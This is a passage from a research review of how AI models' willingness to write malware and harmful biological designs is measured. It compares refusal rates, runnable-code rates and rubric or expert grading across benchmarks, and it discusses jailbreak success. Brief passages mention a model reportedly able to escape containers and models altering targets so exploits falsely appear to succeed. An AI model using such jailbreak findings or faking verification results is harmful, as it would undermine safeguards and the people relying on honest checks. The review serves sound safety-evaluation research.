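Saha and colleagues checked their judges by hand. Several of them independently labelled 100 randomly chosen results for refusal and harmfulness. Their labels differed from the AI judge's in three cases, all from the empty workspace, and in each case either the people or the judge had answered "unclear". They also reviewed 50 verdicts on whether a program ran and found no mistakes. This is reassuring for runnable rates of around 30%, but it is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, which is more than the 4.33% average for single files.

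It is also unclear whether the second agent ran every program. Saha and colleagues instruct it to "simulate or describe" the execution steps as well as to attempt them, and in their sample verdict it explains what error a program "would raise". Some verdicts may therefore be predictions rather than observed results.

### Two models in opposite order

The next table gives the results for each model in the empty workspace, starting with the model that complied most often.

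| Model | Complied | Harmful | Parsed | Ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 86.50% | 78.25% | 68.25% | 21.88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.96% | 77.96% | 75.24% | 41.52% |
| Mistral Large | 77.06% | 74.31% | 68.76% | 41.17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.39% | 70.20% | 60.53% | 22.66% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.65% | 48.91% | 46.46% | 33.67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.99% | 32.01% | 30.76% | 19.35% |
| OpenAI o1 | 24.08% | 22.61% | 16.11% | 10.26% |

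Qwen3-235B looks much safer than Llama 3.1 70B when measured by compliance, but less safe when measured by functional harm. Qwen3 complied with 50.65% of the requests, against 74.39% for Llama, yet 33.67% of the requests to Qwen3 ended in runnable harmful code, against 22.66% for Llama.

The difference between Llama and Qwen3 arose almost entirely at the execution stage. Llama's harmful code usually parsed, but only about 37% of the code that parsed also ran. For Qwen3 the figure was about 72%, perhaps because it was better at programming.

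The percentages need a small correction, which doesn't affect the conclusion. Of the 182 requests, 80 contained an openly malicious word and 102 did not. Saha and colleagues' totals are the unweighted average of the rates for these two groups, so they give the smaller group too much weight. The Llama 3 8B row averages its two published sets of rates in the same way. With every request weighted equally, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 138 requests and produced 41 runnable programs, while Qwen3 complied with 97 and produced 64.

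If the two models really had the same runnable rate, a gap as wide as 41 to 64 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because seven models make 21 pairs and this one stood out only after the results were known. Each request also ran only once.

The reversal came entirely from the requests without openly malicious words. Llama complied with 88 of these and produced 22 runnable programs, while Qwen3 complied with 74 and produced 47. On the openly malicious requests, Llama was higher on both measures. It complied with 50 and produced 19 runnable programs, while Qwen3 complied with 23 and produced 17. An evaluation that used only openly malicious requests would have missed the reversal.

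Refusal rates were also a poor guide to Llama 3 8B, which complied more often than any other model but ranked fifth of the seven for runnable code. The two measures agreed better for GPT-4.1 and o1, which had the lowest rates of both compliance and runnable code, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, which were near the top on both. All seven models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the two measures than about which current model is safer.

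### Differences between kinds of malware

Saha and colleagues also compared eight categories of malware. Agents complied with two-thirds of the requests for adware, which displays unwanted advertising, and with the same share of the requests for phishing tools and for worms. Adware had the highest runnable rate of the eight categories, 55.56%, although it is one of the less damaging kinds of malware. The rate was only about 40% for phishing tools and for worms.

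Agents complied most often with requests for code that exploits a software vulnerability (83.33%), but only 27.78% of these requests produced harmful code that ran. Most of the drop occurred before the code was run, as the AI judge rated only 44.44% of the results harmful. Rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence deep in the operating system, more often failed when run. The judge rated 64.10% of the results harmful and 56.41% parsed, but only 26.50% ran.

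Some of these differences may be due more to the container than to the code. A rootkit typically needs deeper access to the operating system than a container allows, and an exploit needs a vulnerable program to attack. Saha and colleagues partly attribute the drop for viruses and exploits to the privileges and setup that such programs require. The samples may also be small. The percentages for adware and exploits are all multiples of one-eighteenth, so each of these categories may have had as few as 18 runs.

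### Requiring the expected behaviour

Ahmed, Sajid and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAGen*, asked five models to write malware for 15 scenarios, five each for keyloggers (which record what someone types), programs that steal passwords and other data, and ransomware. They needed the samples to test software they were building to defend infected computers by feeding false data to the malware. To pass, a sample had to compile, run and reproduce the behaviour that its scenario called for. They ran the tests in an isolated virtual machine, where the ransomware could damage only dummy files.

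GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o each produced 14 working samples out of 15 at the first attempt, Qwen3-Coder produced 12, and Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 11. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write the samples. A refusal rate would have distinguished Claude from the other four models, but not those four from each other. With only 15 scenarios, though, chance could easily account for the difference between 11 and 14.

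These rates are much higher than those in JAWS-Bench, but Ahmed and colleagues gave the models far more help by supplying descriptions of how such malware behaves and partial code to build on. They also ran the samples on Windows 7, which lacks some of the protections in newer versions. They argue that the functions their samples used are similar enough across versions for a controlled test, but a sample that works on Windows 7 might still fail on a current computer.

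The results can also depend on the machine that runs the code. Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025) tested model-written scripts meant to detect whether they were running on a virtual machine. A script passed if it did not crash and gave the right answer. GPT-4's scripts passed 18 of 20 tests on a physical computer, 10 of 20 on a VMware virtual machine and 3 of 20 on a virtual desktop hosted by Amazon. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scripts passed 18, 12 and 2, respectively. The scores on the physical computer are weak evidence that the scripts worked, because a script that always answered "no" would have passed every test there. In preliminary tests on the Amazon desktop, GPT-5's scripts passed 18 of 20.

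When Netskope asked GPT-5 for a different, openly malicious script, the model supplied what Netskope calls a "safer" version instead of refusing. This version did not do what the company had asked. A judge that searches for refusal phrases would probably count the response as compliance, and the script might also run without errors and return exit code 0. Only a check of what the script does, or a judge that reads the code carefully, would show that the request had failed.

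### Programs that run without doing damage

JAWS-Bench relies on such a judge and on the exit code, and neither shows whether any damage occurred. Programs often handle their own errors and then finish normally, so ransomware that found nothing to encrypt could still return 0. Saha and colleagues call what they measure "deployable" harmful code, which is a stronger claim than their test can support.

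The exit code can also make a working program look like a failed one. Much spyware is meant to run until somebody stops it, so it doesn't return 0 on its own. The verdict on such a program depends on how the judge treats programs that don't finish.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for damage directly, although it studies agents that cause harm by accident while doing ordinary tasks for honest users. Each of its 150 tasks comes with a test that should pass only if one particular kind of damage, such as a deleted file or a weakened access control, is present in the container at the end. Four agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but in 58.2% of all tasks they completed the task and also caused the damage. A conventional test of whether the code worked would have recorded those cases as successes.

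Similar tests of malicious requests would provide better evidence of functional harm than an exit code, but they would also have gaps. Chen, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their tests miss damage that leaves no trace, such as a permission that an agent loosens and later restores, and that each test checks for only one kind of damage. Theft by malware would be especially hard to detect, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Good tests are also hard to write. Three people reviewed 25 of the tasks, and a majority rejected four, using criteria that included whether the test detected the damage correctly.

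### Failures that do not show safety

A program can fail in a container and still be dangerous elsewhere. Ahmed and colleagues also ran 150 samples of real malware, and they could observe only part of one ransomware program's behaviour because it needed to download a component from its operators' server, which was offline by then. Saha and colleagues restricted their agents' network access for safety, so some of the programs in JAWS-Bench may have failed for a similar reason.

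Time limits can have an even larger effect. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) counted most of 5,629 agent runs as successful attacks because the agent had said it would run a harmful command. They could confirm that the command had run in only one case. They attribute this to a 120-second limit and a restrictive test environment, not to caution by the agents.

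Other programs fail because of a small bug that a person could fix. The program in Saha and colleagues' sample verdict used Python's timing functions without importing them first. Adding one line would fix that, but the program counts as a failure just like one that is wrong throughout. The two may be equally useless to an attacker who can't program, but for one who can, the runnable rate understates what the model has supplied. Ahmed and colleagues recorded samples that needed only a minor correction separately from those with serious faults, such as calls to functions that don't exist.

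The 4.33% average for single files in JAWS-Bench shows how hard a low rate can be to interpret. Saha and colleagues point to trouble with editing. Each file had a marker where the missing code should go, and in roughly half of the runs the agent tried and failed at least once to replace it. In about 11% of runs the agent never fixed the problem and either gave up or edited the file wrongly. They also mention programs that couldn't find components they depended on and programs with no entry point.

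The editing trouble can explain only a small part of the drop. On average, 71.17% of the requests produced a harmful file and 4.33% produced one that ran, a difference of about 67 percentage points, but the trouble persisted in only 11% of runs. Some of those runs would not have been part of the 71.17% anyway, because the refusal judge's rules count a file that still contains its marker as a refusal.

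Most of the failures must therefore have had other causes. One may be the files themselves, which came from RMCBench's GitHub collection, because some may not have run in a bare container even when complete. Running the files with their original lines restored would show how many could have passed. Guo and colleagues' check of their own code served this purpose in RedCode.

The rule about unfilled markers also affects the compliance rate. Llama 3.1 70B complied with only 56% of the single-file requests. Saha and colleagues suspect that weaker models like it had difficulty replacing the marker, so some of its apparent refusals may have been failed edits.

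When Saha and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the openly malicious requests directly, 34.14% ended in harmful output. When it worked as an agent in the empty workspace, only 15.00% did, while the other six models all produced harmful results more often as agents. According to the logs, the GPT-4.1 agent had agreed to about 35% of the requests. But it often stopped to ask a question, which an attacker could have answered. Because the test was fully automated, nobody replied and it wrote no files.

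## Grading harmful outputs by rubric and by experts

Evaluators can't always run the code a model produces. The response may be a single function, or a plan with a few lines of code, which someone would first have to build into a program. Testing an exploit requires a copy of the vulnerable software, often in one specific version. Other programs are too dangerous to run, such as a worm that might spread beyond the test machine. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* that test environments need extreme care, because Claude Mythos Preview can reportedly escape from containers. Running exploits at scale is also expensive. The paper reports that evaluation on CyberGym, a large benchmark of real vulnerabilities, takes over $40,000 in model fees and 1,000 hours of high-end processor time.

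The alternative is to have a security professional or an AI model read the output and grade it, usually with a rubric, a written guide to what earns each score. Measuring how closely the code resembles a correct answer is a poor substitute. In an example from *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2022), a study of AI-written offensive code, a correct output scored between 0.11 and 0.31 out of 1 on four measures of text similarity.

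### StrongREJECT

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a rubric that later work on malicious code drew on. An AI judge reads the request and the response, decides whether the model refused, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the response is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

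"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives every refusal a score of 0. A non-refusal rated 4 for specificity (0.75 after rescaling) and 2 for convincingness (0.25) scores 0.5. A response that agrees to help but contains nothing specific or convincing also scores 0. Because the formula averages the two ratings, a response with the highest rating for specificity and the lowest for convincingness still scores 0.5.

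To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues hired five people through a labelling company to rate 1,361 responses to 60 harmful requests. The responses came from using 17 jailbreaks on four models. One of the models had its safety training removed, and was included because the jailbreaks seldom worked on the others. The researchers treated the median of the five ratings for each response as the correct rating.

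A search for refusal phrases overstated the harmfulness of the responses by an average of 0.484 on the 0-to-1 scale. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order to people, with a correlation of −0.39. StrongREJECT overstated harmfulness by only 0.012, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one. Its typical error was 0.077 over all responses but 0.196 over those that people considered at least partly harmful, so it was less accurate on the responses that matter most. The HarmBench classifier did almost as well but missed 21 of the 48 successful attacks in Wan and colleagues' experiment, so a judge that agrees with people on one set of responses may not agree with them on another.

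Souly and colleagues then tested 37 jailbreaks on 313 requests. Most produced poor answers, and only two averaged above 0.5 with GPT-4o. Earlier researchers had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried it, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. They argue that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, an effect later called the jailbreak tax. But an attacker can try many jailbreaks and keep the best answer to each request, which raised GPT-4o's score to 0.95.

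These results are less informative about code. The requests covered subjects such as violence, disinformation and illegal goods, and the researchers chose ones that anybody with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so the labellers needed no special expertise. Labellers without programming expertise could find a program specific and convincing even if it calls a function that doesn't exist.

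### MalwareBench

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, adapted this approach to malicious code. Their benchmark, MalwareBench, has 320 requests, written by specialists on the team. Putting each one through 11 kinds of jailbreak gave another 3,520. An AI judge recorded whether each of 29 models refused, then graded the remaining responses on four levels:

1. The response is incoherent or irrelevant.
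2. It gives the basic idea but no code.
3. It describes the steps in detail and includes brief, flawed code.
4. It describes the steps in full and includes well-developed code that does what the request asked.

Refusals were scored as 0. The abstract gives an average refusal rate of 60.93% for plain requests and 39.92% for jailbroken ones. The 39.92% figure is doubtful because the body of the paper reports that code-writing models refused 51.50% of jailbroken requests and general models refused 41.47%, and the average for all models can't be below both. The main results table gives 49.65%. Jailbreaks clearly lowered the refusal rate, by about 11 percentage points according to the table or 21 according to the abstract.

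Li and colleagues publish average scores, not the share of responses at each level. Dividing a model's average score by the share of requests it did not refuse gives the average score of its non-refusals. With GPT-4o as the judge, that average is about 2.5 across all the models, halfway between an idea without code and a short, flawed program. The table compares three pairs of models with similar refusal rates.

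| Model | Refused, GPT-4o judge | Average score, refusals as 0 | Average quality of the rest | Refused, GPT-4o-mini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 76.08% | 0.82 | 3.4 | 79.20% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 75.09% | 0.41 | 1.6 | 83.35% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 43.13% | 1.52 | 2.7 | 58.84% |
| CodeGen-Multi 350M | 42.95% | 0.63 | 1.1 | 81.19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.55% | 1.95 | 2.9 | 56.39% |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 31.93% | 0.95 | 1.4 | 74.15% |

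Qwen-Turbo and CodeGen-Multi, a very small model, refused almost equally often. But CodeGen-Multi's other responses averaged 1.1, so nearly all of them must have been incoherent or irrelevant. OpenAI's o1-preview refused more than any other model, but when it answered, its responses were about as good as those of DeepSeek-R1, which refused only 25% of the time.

Li and colleagues also state that most of the models gave level 4 responses to more than half of the malicious requests. This can't be true of individual responses, because a model that reached level 4 half the time would average at least 2, and only four of the 29 models averaged that high with GPT-4o as the judge. The statement might hold if they counted a request whenever at least one of its jailbroken versions got a level 4 response.

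The models are old, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that systems available in April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely accessible than 2025 language models had.

To check the AI judges, three specialists labelled 300 responses for refusal and quality, and Li and colleagues mostly took the majority label as correct. GPT-4o matched the reference label exactly for 67.67% of the responses. If levels 1 and 2 count as one grade and levels 3 and 4 as another, agreement rises to 80.33%. A third figure, 89.67%, appears to be agreement on refusal alone, because it equals 100% minus the published false-positive and false-negative rates. GPT-4o was therefore fairly good at recognising refusals and considerably worse at grading the other responses.

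GPT-4o-mini matched the specialists' exact labels only 53% of the time. Its error rates suggest that it wrongly labeled about a quarter of the 300 responses as refusals. These probably included much of the nonsense from the weakest models, since it gave CodeGen-Multi a refusal rate of 81.19%, higher than o1-preview's. A developer relying on this judge might have mistaken CodeGen-Multi's inability to write malware for exceptionally good refusal training.

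### How well experts agree

MalwareBench compares each AI judge with the specialists' majority label, which doesn't show how often the specialists agreed with each other. Studies of related tasks suggest that experts agree reasonably well on simple verdicts and less well on quality. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), three security experts with an average of 7.3 years' experience independently reviewed 300 pieces of non-malicious AI-written code for security flaws. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was .791 for whether the code was secure and .612 for the quality of the security reasoning.

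Agreement can be lower even with a rubric. For *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two researchers used one to grade AI answers to questions about software security. Their kappa was 0.41 on 237 answers from a university course and 0.42 on 365 answers from another dataset. A senior colleague settled the differences. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found agreement of 0.48 to 0.75 between pairs of experts classifying AI-written comments on code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.72 with the expert who agreed most with the others. On that task, replacing one expert with an AI judge would have made about as much difference as replacing that expert with another.

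None of these studies asked experts to grade malware, which could be easier or harder to grade than the material they used. But they are a reason to distrust small differences on a quality scale, even when specialists assign the scores. They also make GPT-4o's 67.67% on MalwareBench hard to interpret, because some of the disagreement may come from the scale. Two competent people could easily differ over whether a program with one obscure bug belongs at level 3 or level 4.

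Experts may also be influenced by each other or by the AI judge. In *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026), two researchers independently checked AI-written programs meant to demonstrate known flaws, and a third settled disagreements. The team then re-examined any verdict that differed from that of GPT, the AI judge. This probably caught some mistakes, but it meant the final human labels were not entirely independent of the judge. AI validation was at most 68% to 79% accurate, which the researchers considered too low to trust blindly.

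### Grading exploits against a known answer

An AI judge may do better with a correct answer to compare against. Chen, Li and colleagues, at Cisco and Michigan State University, asked 17 models to write exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. The test set had 46 that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine and 22 that give access to files outside a permitted folder. GPT-5.2 compared each attempt with a published exploit and scored it out of 26 on eight criteria. An earlier version of the project used o3 as the judge, but o3 became inconsistent as the instructions grew longer and more nuanced.

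A detailed rubric separates qualities that a single score would combine. This one gives up to 5 points for aiming at the right flaw in the right way and up to 5 for working reliably. The remaining criteria include clear logic, a way to confirm success, and documentation. On vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code, o3 averaged highest at 16.96, followed by GPT-5.2 at 16.12, Kimi-K2.5 at 14.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.37. GPT-5.2 graded its own work and may have favoured it.

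But this total does not measure functional harm, because an exploit can earn up to 6 of the 26 points for avoiding destructive actions and guarding against accidental use. Those qualities are good in a demonstration for security researchers, but an attacker may want the opposite. Llama 4 Scout earned 1.83 of its 6.06 points for avoiding damage, about twice what it earned for targeting the right flaw (0.88).

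The scores also leave out refusals, whereas StrongREJECT counts them as zero. This choice can change how the models rank. In early tests, o3 refused about 40% of exploit requests and Claude Opus 4.6 refused under 10%. If those rates had applied here and refusals had scored zero, o3's average would have fallen to about 10 and Opus's only to about 13. These figures are only illustrative, because the early tests used different prompts. An average that leaves out refusals measures the quality of the exploits a model writes, while one that counts them as zero measures how much an attacker gets from a typical request.

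### What reading and running each reveal

Chen, Li and colleagues did not run the exploits, leaving that to future work. Their judge could therefore give high marks to code that looks right but fails. In JAWS-Bench's empty workspace, fewer than half of the results that an AI judge rated harmful actually ran. *AnyPoC* (2026) found that about half of the candidate exploits produced by ordinary coding agents did not work or were otherwise invalid.

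Running the code can also mislead. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write exploits for 20 known flaws in Java programs. To pass, an exploit had to finish normally and print a success message, which it was supposed to do only after checking that the attack had worked. When the agents had a suspected path to the flaw, the exploit also had to reach the end of that path. Of 338 runs, 116 passed, but tracing which lines of the target program had run showed that 51 of those never reached the real flaw. *SmartPoC* (2025) warns that a model can also change the target's behaviour so that the attack appears to succeed. Its system includes checks designed to prevent this, and experts upheld over 98% of the exploits it confirmed.

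Expert review is most useful when code fails, because a test records only the failure, while an expert can estimate how long the code would take to fix. *PentestEval* (2025) describes an exploit by GPT-4o that supplied four of the twelve parameters it needed, and other exploits that referred to files or scripts that did not exist. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (2025), no model wrote a working exploit for security exercises that the researchers had altered to prevent memorised answers, yet GPT-4o's attempts contained only minimal errors. *LLMalMorph* (2025) treats the human effort needed to get AI-altered malware working as a research question.

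Experts can also recognise sophistication, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't show. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) examines exploits that two AI agents wrote for a previously unknown flaw. With no public exploit to copy, the agents had to work out the attack by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error. A pass-or-fail test would give the same result if they had found the attack online.

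The table compares the three methods.

| Question | AI judge with a rubric | Expert reading | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code address the request? | Usually a good guide | Yes | Only with a check for the requested effect |
| Does it work? | May reward code that only looks complete | A better estimate, but can miss small bugs | Yes, for the conditions tested |
| How much repair does it need? | A rough estimate | A good estimate | No, unless someone examines the failure |
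| Is it sophisticated? | A rough estimate | Yes, though experts may disagree | No |
| Would it harm a real target? | No | An informed guess | Only if the test resembles the target |

Some evaluations combine the methods. According to Chen, Li and colleagues, experts evaluated PwnGPT, a system that writes exploits for hacking competitions, by running each exploit in an environment they had set up by hand. They could excuse certain failures after inspecting the output. This gives credit for near misses, but it depends on expert judgement and takes a lot of labour.

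ExploitBench gives partial credit automatically, using 16 checks in five tiers that range from reaching the flawed code to taking control of the program. Bollwerk's *ExploitBench*, a commentary on the benchmark, reports results for 41 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Publicly available models reached the flawed code in almost every case but did not reliably get past V8's internal defences. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, passed every check on 18 of the 41 bugs. The checks distinguish a near miss from a complete failure without relying on anyone's opinion, but someone has to design them for each kind of target, and they can't measure how much repair a failed exploit needs.

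### Calibrating an AI judge

Expert grading is expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on labels for 1,361 responses, about $1.84 each, and their labellers were not security specialists. Their AI judge could grade a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests for under $1 in total. Calibration is a compromise in which people label a sample of responses and the evaluator uses those labels to estimate and correct the judge's errors on the rest.

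MalwareBench reports enough data to correct the AI judges' refusal rates for their errors, although Li and colleagues do not do so. The average refusal rate was 45.05% according to GPT-4o, 63.20% according to GPT-4o-mini and 40.68% according to Llama 3.3. On the 300 labelled responses, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini apparently overcounted refusals by 4.3 and 23.3 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 undercounted them by 7 points. Correcting for these errors gives 40.7%, 39.9% and 47.7%, which narrows the gap between the highest and lowest estimates from over 22 points to about 8. This assumes that the sample resembles the full set of responses. A single correction for all 29 models could also be wrong for any one of them, especially for the small models whose nonsensical outputs GPT-4o-mini seems to have misclassified as refusals.

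The sample used to check a judge also has to be large enough to estimate its accuracy precisely. *RiskyPy* (2026) reports that an AI judge tracked human judgement on whether ordinary code worked, but the comparison used only 30 examples. If a judge is correct on 80% of 30 examples, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. With 300 examples, it is about 4.5.

To save effort, Yang and colleagues used three AI judges and had people label only a sample of the agent runs on which the judges disagreed, without seeing the judges' verdicts. They then applied the success rate in that sample to all the disputed runs and accepted the unanimous verdicts. This is efficient if the judges make different mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake that all three share. If all three mistook a plausible but broken program for a working one, no person would check it. Evaluators can reduce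 this risk by also labelling some unanimous cases and, where it is safe, running the code.

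## Whether refusal rates track functional harm across models

The share of requests that end in working harmful output is the product of two factors,

(1 − refusal rate) × share of answered requests whose output works

where an answered request is one that the model did not refuse. The refusal rate determines the first factor. The second depends mostly on the model's ability, and a refusal test doesn't measure it. If ability varies widely between models, it can outweigh large differences in refusals. If abler models also refuse more, the two factors work against each other, and the ranking by refusals may have little to do with the ranking by harm.

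### Willing models that lack the ability

Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, tested seven models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, small enough that future malware might contain one. Each model had to write a backdoor and a program that lists a computer's folders, in both Python and Lua, a less common language. The score was the chance that at least one of five attempts would work.

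Models with fewer than 300 million parameters scored at or near zero on every task. On the folder task in Python, a model with 360 million parameters scored 53.9%, one with 500 million scored 81.2% and the largest scored 72.2%. Chance could explain these differences. The backdoor task was much harder, and with the plainest version of the request, the largest model scored 5.0% in Python and zero in Lua.

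The largest model's scores depended heavily on how the researchers presented the task. Its best scores were 99% or higher on both tasks in both languages, while the 500-million-parameter model never exceeded 30% on the backdoor in the same comparison. A very small model could therefore comply with every request and do no damage, but one poor result doesn't establish that a model can't do a task. Hortea and colleagues also used only two tasks and did not test whether the programs would evade antivirus software.

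Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, separated willingness from ability by testing three sizes of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder with and without its refusals. They asked each model to rewrite a safe program to contain a common security flaw, in order to produce training data for tools that detect such flaws. As released, the largest model (14 billion parameters) refused every request and the smallest (3 billion) refused almost none. With refusals removed, the largest was one of the two most capable models, succeeding 88–97% of the time. The smallest, which had refused least, was the least capable, succeeding 25–48% of the time.

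RedCode, the 2024 benchmark by Guo and colleagues, provides similar evidence. Young and Moody highlight its finding that more capable models such as GPT-4 wrote more sophisticated and effective harmful programs. The virus scans only modestly support this finding, since they flagged more programs from the GPT-4 agent than from the Mistral agent, but few from either.

### An audit of 32 models

The most direct statistical test comes from biology. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) sent 631 requests for harmful biological designs to 32 models, with each model receiving each request once. They checked whether the model complied, whether its output was a plausible design and whether software predicted that the design would be harmful. Their functional harmfulness rate is the share of all requests that passed every check. It resembles the runnable rate for code, but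 uses a software prediction instead of running the program.

Twenty of the 32 models refused fewer than 5% of the requests. The functional rate nevertheless ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%. Even among the ten models that refused nothing, it ranged from 0% to 24.4%.

The table shows eight of the models. The last column is the functional rate divided by the share of requests that the model answered.

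| Model | Refused | Predicted functional, of all requests | Predicted functional, of answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 50.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7% | 43.3% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 24.1% | 41.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2% | 11.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 0.3% | about 2 of 16 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
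| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 0.0% | – |

GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, but their functional rates were almost the same because GPT-5.2's answers were functional more often. If the requests GPT-5.2 refused were like the ones it answered, refusing lowered its functional rate from about 42% to 24%. Even so, someone comparing the two models by refusal rate would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.2 was much safer.

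Quan and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.05 between models' refusal and functional rates, which is indistinguishable from zero. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. If models that refused more were reliably safer, the correlation would have been strongly negative.

That figure combines two opposite patterns. Five models refused more than 90% of the requests, and their functional rates averaged 0.34%, compared with 15.93% for the other 27. Among those 27, models that refused more tended to produce more functional output (correlation +0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.73). Among models that refused less than 10% of requests, the correlation fell to +0.31 and was no longer statistically significant.

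Refusing some requests presumably doesn't make a model's other answers more dangerous. Quan and colleagues attribute the positive correlation to a confounder, ability in biology, which is associated with both measurements. The more capable models declined more of the requests, perhaps because they better recognised what the requests were for, and they also produced better designs when they complied.

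The measure of ability was the share of requests for which a model produced a well-formed output, whether or not that output was plausible. This share averaged 46.9% for models that refused some requests and 28.1% for models that refused few. Its correlation with the functional rate was 0.82, both before and after adjusting for refusals.

This measure of ability will inevitably have some correlation with the functional rate, because only well-formed outputs can pass the later checks. Refusals also lower it, so it partly measures willingness. Quan and colleagues reply that the built-in link is loose, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results support them. It produced well-formed outputs for 79.4% of requests but had a functional rate of only 11.1%. A score on harmless biology tasks would still have been a cleaner measure. It would also have covered Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, whose ability the audit could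 not measure because they refused every request.

Nine of the 27 models that refused 90% or less had functional rates below 5%. Quan and colleagues attribute these low rates to limited ability and expect the apparent safety to decline as the models improve. An update could make a harmless model dangerous without changing its refusal rate.

Near-complete refusal was also less reliable than the main results suggest. Quan and colleagues reworded 50 of the requests in four ways and sent them to seven models. GPT-5's functional rate rose as high as 52% and GPT-5 Mini's as high as 58%, while three models that seldom refused stayed between 18% and 44%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 0% under every rewording. With 50 requests, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, far too small to explain the difference between the GPT-5 and Claude models. GPT-5 had originally refused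 97.5% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98.3%, so the original refusal rates did not predict this difference.

### What may carry over to code

Quan and colleagues deliberately did not make or test any of the designs in a laboratory, so "functional" means only that an output passed their software checks. The rates also depend on the cutoffs they chose. A stricter cutoff for plausibility reduced GPT-4o's functional rate from 25.2% to 4.8%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 50.7% to 42.2%. It would also have rejected a third of the real examples used for calibration. The models at the top and bottom mostly kept their places, but the exact percentages should be given little weight.

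The basic mechanism should apply to code too, since a model needs both willingness and ability to produce working malware, but the correlation may be quite different from the one in biology. Saha and colleagues' results for seven models in JAWS-Bench's empty workspace allow a rough comparison. The rank correlation between the models' compliance rates and runnable rates is 0.61, despite the reversal between Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.05 in the biology audit. Compliance was therefore a better guide to functional harm in this coding test, although with only seven models the correlation could easily be due to chance.

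Most of the mismatch in JAWS-Bench comes from Llama 3 8B, the small model that complied most often but ranked fifth for runnable code. Without it, the correlation is 0.94. Dropping a model after seeing the results inflates the correlation, but we would expect this pattern if differences in ability were the main reason compliance and harm differ.

Models may differ less in coding ability than in biology ability, at least on easy tasks. In Carleo and colleagues' experiment, the model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 14 billion once neither refused. If most models in a comparison can write a simple piece of malware, they differ mainly in whether they will. Models still differ in ability on harder work, such as writing exploits. MalwareBench also shows signs of the same confounding in code. OpenAI's o1-preview refused more than any other model, but when it did answer,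 its responses were among the best.

A weak model may be more useful to a programmer than to someone designing a biological agent. The programmer can run the code, send the model the error message and try again within seconds, but testing a biological design takes a laboratory. The share of first attempts that work may therefore understate how much a weak model helps a persistent attacker who is writing code.

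### Strict and lenient counts

A broader definition of refusal might track harm better, since it would also count answers that withhold something. *RefusalBench* compares two definitions, though it does not test whether the answers work. Its 141 biology requests come in 47 sets of three, each applying the same research task to a harmless, a borderline and a higher-risk subject. Nineteen models answered each request five times.

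The strict count, which covers outright refusals and deflections, gave an overall refusal rate of 30.2%. The lenient count, which also includes partial answers and responses with no usable content, gave 47.3%. The two counts ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997.

The two rankings agree less closely on the higher-risk requests alone, where the published breakdown of responses implies a correlation of about 0.90. DeepSeek R1's rank changes the most. It never refused a higher-risk request, so it ranks last of the 19 models on the strict count, but it gave only partial answers to 36.2% of these requests and ranks eleventh on the lenient count.

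Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the higher-risk requests but gave partial answers to at least 10% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64.3%. Some partial answers may leave out the dangerous step, while others may be complete enough to use and only add a warning. Neither count separates the two kinds, because the strict count treats all partial answers as compliance and the lenient count treats them all as refusals.

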